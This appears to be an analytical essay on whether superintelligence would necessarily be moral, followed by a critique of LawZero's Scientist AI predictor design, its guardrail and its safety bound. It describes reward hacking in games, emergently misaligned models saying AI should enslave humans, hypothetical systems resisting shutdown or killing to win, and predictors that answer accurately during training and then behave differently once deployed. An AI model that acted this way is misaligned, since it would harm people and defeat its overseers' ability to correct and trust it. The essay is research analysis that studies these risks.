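Specialists are divided about the premises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of those who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The share who hold both views could be from about 7% to 41%. It would be 27% if the views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure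 is probably lower.

### Reason and desire

The classic reason to doubt that knowledge alone motivates anyone comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume divides reasoning into two types. The first deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes someone only because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. The second deals with causes and effects. It can show people what will bring them pain or pleasure, but learning about the connection wouldn't move them if they were indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume concludes that reason only directs impulses that come from somewhere else.

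Suppose an aid official and a grain speculator both accept the forecaster's 30% estimate. The official books trucks and the speculator buys sorghum. They have the same belief, so the difference must come from what they want. A system that wanted nothing could hold the same belief and not act on it.

Hume adds that desires don't represent the world, so they can't be true or false. A desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He therefore sees nothing irrational in preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. He thinks people believe otherwise because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. An aid worker may feel that the facts alone make her send food, when she is acting on a desire she barely notices.

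According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Hume's view of motivation is probably still the dominant one, but several prominent philosophers reject it. John McDowell and some others think that moral beliefs necessarily motivate when they come from a complete understanding of a situation and of how to live. On their view, someone who isn't moved has failed to understand something. This would strongly support the convergence argument, since a superintelligence should understand more than anyone. But like the claim that "Cold Wisdom" is shallow, the view may simply include concern in the definition of understanding. A defender would need to identify something the unmoved mind gets wrong.

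Other philosophers think that moral judgments motivate because they are a kind of desire. On this view, judging that famine is terrible partly consists in wanting it to stop. But this makes it much harder to see how an inquirer could arrive at moral judgments by gathering evidence. Treating them as more like ordinary beliefs makes it easier to explain how inquiry could establish them, but harder to explain why they must motivate.

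J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that if there were objective values, knowing them would have to both show people what to pursue and make them pursue it. He thought nothing in the world was like that, so he rejected the premise that there are moral truths. Plato, as Mackie reads him, accepts all four premises and thinks people could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers today uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces an overriding motive. The premise that moral motivation would prevail is therefore the least popular of the four, and many realists who accept the others would reject it.

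### The amoralist

The standard objection to motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, is the amoralist, someone who seems to make moral judgments like anyone else but doesn't care about them. Bromwich (2013) says that externalists, who reject internalism, point to psychopaths and depressed people as everyday examples. A severely depressed man might know that he ought to visit his dying brother but feel no urge to get out of bed.

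Internalists can reply that the amoralist isn't sincerely judging anything to be right. He may use "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or he may not have fully mastered the concept. Dung argues that this reply defeats the convergence argument because it makes internalism a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, and we can't predict from it what a clever mind will want. If a superintelligence explained flawlessly why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could accept the case as possible and say that the system never genuinely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

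If making a genuine moral judgment includes being motivated, then it isn't purely cognitive, and better cognition doesn't guarantee it. This would be a problem for a defender of convergence who argued that a superintelligence must be able to make such judgments because people can and it exceeds them in nearly every cognitive domain.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. This view allows for a depressed man who isn't motivated by his moral judgments. It also allows for an indifferent superintelligence, which might not be psychologically normal or might have other goals that override its moral motivation.

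If strong internalism is true and the famine forecaster has no preferences, it can't sincerely judge that the agency ought to send food. It could still predict what officials, priests and moral philosophers would say about it. When morality matters to a forecast, it is nearly always because people's beliefs about what is right affect how they vote, fight and spend money. Forecasts of moral opinion in the distant future may be an exception. Some philosophers think the wrongness of slavery helps to explain why people abolished it. If they're right, a forecaster might need to know moral truths to predict what people will condemn in 2100. It would have to treat those truths as facts that influence people, which doesn't obviously require being moved by them.

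### Bostrom's defence of separation

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He accepts that Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action supports the thesis, but argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. If moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might still have a standing desire strong enough to override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires but still steers towards a goal.

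Bostrom argues that an agent may plan superbly without the faculty for grasping moral facts. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if those facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. But such an agent would judge moral questions poorly, even if it forecast famines well.

| Premise | Critic | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Mackie | Nothing in the world could both guide and move everyone who knew it |
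| A superb inquirer would find them | Bostrom | An intelligent agent might lack the necessary beliefs or faculty |
| | Dung | If strong internalism is true, a clever system might make no genuine moral judgments |
| Judging something right motivates | Hume | A belief needs a desire before it can move anyone |
| | Externalists | Amoralists are possible |
| That motivation would prevail | Bostrom | A standing desire could be stronger |

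Only one of these critics has to be right for the convergence argument to fail. A superintelligence might still become moral in some other way, so the failure wouldn't show that it would be indifferent or cruel. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine whether an AI might treat people well because doing so was useful to it, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They consider each possibility either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about.

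### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is the best-known attempt to show that a preference can be irrational in itself. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone would. If his preference is irrational even though he has no false beliefs, Hume was wrong about what makes a desire unreasonable. A willingness to turn people into paperclips might be irrational in the same way, in which case a perfectly rational mind wouldn't have it.

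*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) retells the philosopher Sharon Street's story of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel. She might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she would know every detail of that plan and try to thwart it. If she didn't think ahead, and the hospital charged $50 for cancelling, she could lose $50 every week and never have the operation.

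Petersen argues that Hortense, whose goals change twice a week, fails even by Bostrom's standard of intelligence. Bostrom says intelligent agents have a reason to keep their final goals from changing, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that these changes of preference complicate Parfit's example.

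Street also described a coherent version of this man. He still feels pain on Tuesdays, but it troubles him no more than it would trouble the Buddha. He could wake up, notice how calmly he was taking a severe pain, and work out that it was Tuesday. His preference for Tuesday operations seems quite sensible, since he won't suffer from them as other people would.

Neither version shows that a paperclip maximiser is irrational. Hortense's goals conflict over time, but a paperclip maximiser always wants paperclips. The calm man is coherent and doesn't seem irrational. Parfit needs someone who is fully coherent, will suffer terribly on Tuesday and still doesn't care. Many people would call that person irrational, and they may be right, but they would mean that he fails to respond to what matters. It doesn't follow that he predicts or plans badly. Parfit stipulated that the man has no false beliefs,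 so if the example is possible, a person can have accurate beliefs and a crazy preference.

### Learning a final goal

Petersen's own argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a machine's goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague, because it leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal was.

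People seem to learn what they want. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money, and most readers think he has improved. Yet learning a final goal can at first seem impossible, because a system needs a standard to judge one goal better than another, and meeting that standard then looks like its real final goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists this puzzle among the main philosophical problems for attempts to have AI systems learn human values. Petersen suggests that people use coherence as their standard, meaning how well their goals fit with one another and with their beliefs about the world. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal.

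He then argues that coherence leads to ethics:

- A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves.
- Software can copy, merge and rewrite itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that shares its goals.
- It would also see itself as a successor, aimed at a goal by its human designers, so their intentions would help determine what its goal was.
- The designers inherited goals from other people in turn, and no sharp line separates one chain of goals from another.
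- The AI would therefore look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to what ethical reasoning is.

The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from helping successors to serving designers. An agent helps its successors because they will pursue what it wants now, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. A daughter who knows that her parents had her so that someone would run the family shop can coherently decide to become a pilot, because knowing their goals does not make those goals hers. Coherence is also compatible with cruelty. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

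Petersen argues about what is likely, and he accepts that an unethical superintelligence may be possible. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He allows that a superintelligence might have a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely specified paperclip, and says his argument wouldn't apply to it. The argument also has little bearing on a predictor with no goals, which has only its beliefs to make coherent.

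### Could a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, when they say that AI could escape human control. They mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A foot soldier uses instrumental intelligence to carry out an order, but the general commanding the army has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

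Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, this system could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it killed everyone. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think a system that can consider bribery and murder should also be able to reflect on its own goal, and that it is arbitrary to suppose it could do one but not the other.

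Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't come to believe that it is. Similarly, if a system's goal is to win at Go and "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the system will correctly conclude that keeping promises isn't better than breaking them, other things being equal. This reply isn't enough by itself, because a superintelligence would know that people don't use the word that way. But Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the system's goal. The system might accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still say that it cares only about Go.

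He also explains why a system that examined its goal would usually keep it. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard switching almost always loses. He describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser starts caring about ecosystems. The maximiser would accept, because that leads to more paperclips.

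Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the premises of the convergence argument were true. He calls the combination of premises needed to make every superintelligence moral the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him a middle possibility, in which the goals of superintelligences might settle at one of several stable points as they reflected. Intelligence would then rule out many goals without selecting the right one.

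People do change their deepest goals, which gives Müller and Cannon some support. Dung replies that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply, although they presumably still want food. Dung has a stronger reply to the claim that superior moral reasoning would make a system moral. He argues that, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still not want to do what they recommend.

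Müller and Cannon briefly consider whether a system could have moral insight without moral motivation. They agree that it might, but say that anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. Their own position seems to need at least as much defense, because they have shown that a general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but not that asking would give it a new motive.

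### Is goodness a natural category?

A more modest claim is that good values form a natural category, one that any capable learner will learn to represent. Trees are plausibly such a category. Knowing that an object is a tree lets a learner predict a great deal about it, so very different learners would all find the category useful. If goodness is similar, a system that learned enough about the world would have a concept of it, whatever its goals.

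In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation with a sceptic, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. The sceptic thinks that neither people nor AI systems have found a category of "good" to grasp. If they had, they should be able to settle long-standing disputes about abortion or prisons, much as people who understand integration can calculate areas. Davidad replies that mathematicians found the area of a circle many centuries before they had a formal definition of an integral.

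Some of davidad's evidence is weak. He says his confidence returned over the previous year because he talked to language models, which are very good at producing text that people find persuasive. The sceptic points out that models give contradictory moral answers when the prompt changes. The sceptic also usefully distinguishes understanding what is good from understanding what people think is good. Training a model to predict human writing strongly favours learning what people think is good, even if there is no natural category for what is good.

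Even if davidad is right, a system can represent a category without adopting it as a goal. A bank's fraud detector may represent fraud very well, and a thief who stole the software could use it to find frauds that would go undetected.

The same is true of a more general system. Let G(x) be its estimate of how good an outcome x would be, and P(x) the number of paperclips in that outcome. Suppose it chooses the outcome that maximizes aG(x) + bP(x). If a is positive, the system gives some weight to goodness. If a is zero, it ignores goodness, and if a is negative, it seeks bad outcomes. G can be equally accurate in all three cases. Davidad accepts the distinction, saying that current models still often deceive their users and "do not robustly instantiate" the good. He hopes that if a model already has the concept, developers will find it much easier to make the model act on it.

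According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence, so engineers couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other. If Railton is right, training a system for excellent judgment would tend to make it morally sensitive too. But the system might still notice what is morally relevant without caring about it, and he doesn't say that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

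### What AI models show

Dung's main evidence that ability and goals are separable in practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train systems to do very well on almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some systems have learned to collect points in video games by circling forever instead of playing as their designers intended. This supports the claim that people could build capable systems with arbitrary goals, at least for narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such varied rewards to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence. He also notes that the evidence may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

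In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) studied how far scores on safety tests simply reflect general ability. They combined many models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and measured how closely each safety test tracked it. Scores closely tracked capability on tests of whether a model could recognise what people consider right and wrong. They tracked it much less on a test of how models behaved in text adventure games, where they could lie or harm others to get ahead. The models are now old, but the pattern is what one would expect if capable learners come to represent moral categories without necessarily acting on them. It suggests that ordinary training tends to produce moral knowledge along with general ability, but that good conduct needs something more.

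In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed how easily a model's conduct can change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. None of the examples discussed ethics. On selected unrelated questions, the trained model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The change therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, since the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

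This is evidence about what people can build. A small amount of training turned a capable model towards bad behaviour, and it is hard to see how training on insecure code could have removed any of its moral knowledge. But the result also suggests that a model's values are connected. A developer who tried to remove only one kind of concern might change many others, so this method could have difficulty producing a model that was indifferent to people but otherwise honest. Many of the altered model's answers were also malicious rather than indifferent, and malice requires attention to what people care about.

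Good behaviour learned in one setting can also spread to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits.

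Models that practised giving moral advice behaved better themselves, but this does not clearly support the premise that moral judgment motivates. The models had probably already learned moral truths from human writing, and the training also reinforced particular ways of responding, which carried over into their own behaviour. The result bears on both what people can build and what training tends to produce. Developers can make good conduct more widespread, but this depends on which lessons they choose, and similar methods might spread indifference.

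Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, which show only that some kinds of training generalize well. But Lindsey's finding counts against assuming that current training produces a system that cares either in every context or in none. A model might show concern when a user describes a starving family, but give such families no weight when it generates 500 famine probabilities overnight for an automated program.

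## Building a predictor with no stake in outcomes

If alignment training gives a model concern in some contexts and not others, a developer who wanted a famine forecaster that was indifferent in every context would need a different kind of training. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system's central component, the Predictor, could be both accurate and safe because it has nothing to gain from its answers.

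The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Bengio compares such a system to a climate model, which doesn't make its forecast gloomier to change a government's policy. But a climate model works with temperatures and pressures, while the Predictor would learn mostly from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

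### Separating facts from claims

Suppose a government spokesman says that the district's harvest was good. An ordinary language model learns to produce text like his. LawZero would first convert his words into a record that he made this claim, with the date and place. The record is true even if the harvest failed. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and they reserve a separate factual syntax for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results. They record anything doubtful as a communication act. They call this process contextualisation.

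The Predictor then has to explain why the spokesman said what he did. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. The Explainer must always include the claim itself, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that the harvest was good. It can also estimate how likely it is that the spokesman was lying or had relied on inflated figures. If a thousand websites repeat his claim, the Predictor gets a thousand records of people repeating it, and copying may explain those better than a good harvest does.

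The factual syntax also lets people ask whether the harvest was good, rather than what somebody would say about it. But most verified facts come from mathematics, computing and science, while on politics or psychology there are often only communication acts. Bengio told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the verified facts mainly serve to teach the system the syntax. It should then be able to use that syntax for other subjects, because the words are the same and facts about the world usually explain what people say better than other people's statements do.

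This may not work, because the factual statement "the harvest was good" might come to mean something closer to "officials regard the harvest as good", which would fit much of the same data. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this kind of drift in meaning (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025). He and his colleagues expect a wrong meaning to fit badly with crop measurements, translations and paraphrases, but they say researchers still need to test this premise.

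### Training towards a fixed target

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating a prior on all the data. The prior, P_0, gives some probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and more to models with shorter descriptions. If D_n is a dataset of n contextualised records, the posterior is

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

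and the right answer to a question about y in context x is P_n(y | x). The Predictor, Q, is a neural network that approximates these answers. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero if Q matches P_n on every question and positive otherwise.

The prior and the data determine the posterior, regardless of who asks or what they plan to do with the answer, though there are far too many hypotheses for anyone to calculate it exactly. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects of giving it. Such an answer can still be badly wrong. If nobody recorded that a well had run dry, the posterior might give famine a 5% chance when anyone living nearby would say 60%.

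The argument for accuracy assumes that Q gets closer to P_n as training continues, and its guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. One guarantee is that false confidence should become rare. With a margin of 10%, for example, the Predictor is falsely confident if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

A forecaster that gave every district a 40% chance of famine would never fail this test, although it would have no resolution. Bengio accepts something similar in his talk, saying that the system might know things and not tell people, but that they could trust it whenever it was confident. That may be enough for a safety check, because people can treat an uncertain answer as a reason not to act. But an aid agency choosing between districts needs the Predictor to come close to the posterior on questions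 where the right answer is neither near 0% nor near 100%.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The most distinctive requirement is consequence invariance, which means that no part of the training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out training on human approval, since approval is an effect of the answer. It also rules out some practices that look harmless, such as an aid agency trying out several versions of the famine forecaster and keeping the one with the best Brier score on live forecasts. A version might score well by influencing events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then throws the game.

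Developers may still compare versions on fixed past data. They may also record what happened after a forecast and add it to the dataset for a later Predictor. But a company that kept the versions its customers liked best, as most companies do with their products, would be selecting for consequences, even if its training code didn't reward them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected to train a pure predictor by rewarding it for making good predictions in the future. A system with that goal might lie now to get more computing power later. It might even prefer a world without people, because that world would be easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only to explain data that already exist. If asked, it could still forecast the consequences of its own answers. For example, it could predict the effects of a famine warning without being rewarded for causing them.

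Good calibration can't rule out that a predictor is covertly steering outcomes. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple world in which a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each turn. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Suppose it announces 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever the marker is to the right. Its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, and the marker will keep returning to 10.

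The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry to exclude this predictor. The prior doesn't favour left over right, so swapping the two directions throughout the future must also swap an invariant predictor's answers. If it pulled the marker towards 10, it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. A predictor that pulled the marker towards 0 would still satisfy the definition, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. The definition therefore excludes only preferences that break a symmetry in the prior.

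The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network almost certainly isn't, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat mirror-image predictors alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour and that they haven't fully worked out how the formal definition relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

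In an earlier version of their introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in which outcomes its predictions bring about. The July 2026 version has "is given no stake" instead. The later wording is more accurate because the requirement describes what training supplies, and a trained network might still have acquired a preference by accident.

### When a forecast changes the event

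Some forecasts affect whether they come true. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose depositors trust an AI system's forecasts about their bank. If the system announces a less than 50% chance of a bank run, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%.

| Announced probability | Resulting chance of a run | Does the forecast match? | Expected Brier penalty |
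|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 49% | 10% | No | 0.242 |
| 50% | 98% | No | 0.25 |
| 98% | 98% | Yes | 0.0196 |

Forecasts of 10% and 98% are both calibrated, but 98% has a much better expected score. A forecaster that chose its announcements for accuracy would therefore announce 98%, causing about 98 runs across 100 such banks instead of 10. The Brier score doesn't prevent this because it is proper only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

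If a forecast of p makes the true chance p, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is smallest when p is close to 0% or 100%. The forecaster therefore favours whichever announcement makes the event most predictable, and it doesn't need to want banks to fail. If a low announcement had reduced the chance of a run to 1%, the same forecaster would have prevented runs.

Scientist AI avoids this by never asking the Predictor to choose an announcement. During training, it asks what the chance of a run would be if the system announced 10%, and what it would be if the system announced 98%. Each question has one right answer. Bengio and colleagues write such questions with a "do" operator, which means that something outside the Predictor sets the announcement. An announcement q is consistent if

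q = Q(run | do(announce q))

so 10% and 98% are both consistent.

The Scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, selects which of the two forecasts to release. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit, and one may be to pick the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which here is 10%. The people who write the criteria therefore make the choice, and any concern for the depositors comes from them.

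LawZero's researchers have also suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*). If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the rule also selects 10% in this case. But if a low announcement gave another bank a 2% chance of a run and a high one gave it 60%, the rule would select 60% and make a run much more likely, even though it chose without regard to consequences.

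In other cases no forecast is consistent. Suppose the chance of famine is 60% if the forecaster announces less than 40%, because nobody sends food, and 10% if it announces 40% or more, because food arrives. Bengio and colleagues say the Scaffold can then release the forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch. Announcing 39% would be 21 points too low and announcing 40% would be 30 points too high, so this rule would select 39% and nobody would send food. It would be better to tell the agency that the chance of famine is 60% without food and 10% with it, and let the agency decide.

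That advice is useful only if both probabilities are accurate, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. The system announces only one forecast for each event, so there is no data on what a different forecast would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and training on the results, but what the system learns from them might not apply to a real bank.

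### The guardrail

The Scaffold also uses the Predictor to check whether an answer is safe to release. The Predictor estimates the probability of some harmful event if the Scaffold gives the answer and if it gives none. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by at least a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds it.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were only 1% when the system stayed silent, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm from 1 to 99 to 3 to 7, a factor of about 42. This is an increase of about 3.7 in the log-odds, and the system would withhold the answer if α were lower than this increase.

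People decide which events the guardrail treats as harmful and how much extra risk to accept, and the Predictor supplies only probabilities. It would still be misleading to call the combined system indifferent to outcomes, because predicted harm influences what it releases. LawZero says that a system "cares" about consequences in a minimal sense if they influence its outputs in some way, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail already makes a goal-directed choice. The design puts any preference about outcomes in a rule that people can read, rather than in the neural network.

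Under this rule, not answering counts as the safe option. That works for a question about toxins, but withholding a famine warning could lead to thousands of deaths, and the guardrail cannot require a warning. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each answer raised the odds of a disaster by 10%, each would be allowed under a threshold of 0.1, but 100 such answers could multiply the odds nearly 14,000 times. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from the whole deployment. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that even a guardrail with a perfect posterior would stay within this limit, so they have to assume it.

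### The safety bound

A guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm. Training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern that lets a disaster through. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. To define the other two terms, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far each Predictor is from the posterior.

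R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100%.

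The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The average over all bands is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The theorem is hard to dispute, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but they haven't measured either.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

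Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence. If a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of Predictors had it, the share would be 1%.

Bengio uses Go to make the same point about rarity. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play has about a 10<sup>−200</sup> chance of winning. A network trained only to predict experts' moves was never rewarded for winning, but someone who played the moves it predicted would win far more often. A property can be extremely rare among random networks and still be common among trained ones if it goes along with predicting well.

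Bengio and colleagues could reply that a dangerous Predictor must predict less well, because it has to depart from the posterior, and that training penalises every departure. But the penalty could be tiny. If the training objective averaged over a trillion equally weighted questions, with a penalty of at most 1 on each, 10,000 false answers would add no more than 0.00000001 to it. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to give substantial weight to questions about safety.

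The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. Since training never rewards danger directly, it could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect training. Researchers could look for such correlations by testing whether the signals that guide training also predict a proxy for danger among networks with similar losses.

They could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody could generate enough accurate ones to estimate what share are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest adapting sampling methods from statistical physics.

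### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if both factors were tiny, the theorem would cover only harm from goals hidden in the Predictor. It doesn't cover people who use honest answers to do harm, or scattered mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it and the Predictor may count as safe under the theorem.

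The guarantee doesn't extend to agents built on top of the Predictor either. Anyone could build one by repeatedly asking the Predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has worked on a version of the design for agents with similar guarantees, but the July paper leaves such agents and interactions between several Predictors for later.

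Another gap is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its answers may not reflect that knowledge. Scientist AI addresses part of this problem with an Explainer that gives its reasons in ordinary language and a Predictor that assigns a probability to each. A false justification should then conflict with the Predictor's other answers, and training penalises such conflicts. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may contain beliefs it can't put into words.

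They also don't guarantee that the Predictor will learn moral truths. "Torture is wrong" would enter the data as a record that somebody said so, which people can accept whether or not they believe in moral facts. The Predictor might therefore learn a great deal about moral opinion without learning any moral truths, if they exist. According to LawZero, the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but the Predictor could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

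### Could goals arise anyway?

One objection is that a predictor good enough to forecast wars would have to manage its own reasoning, choosing which hypotheses to examine and when to stop. A network might learn an internal process that does this by pursuing a goal, and that goal might differ from the one its developers trained it for. Such a process could answer accurately throughout training to keep developers from changing it, then behave differently once people relied on it.

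The design puts most of this work outside the Predictor. The Explainer searches for ideas, and Fornasiere and colleagues say it wouldn't matter if some of its arguments were misleading or self-serving, provided the Predictor judged them neutrally. They compare the arrangement to a court that weighs charges brought by the police. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a plan. Bengio and colleagues say the same bound would apply even if the Predictor did develop a goal, because the bound covers dangerous patterns of answers whatever their cause.

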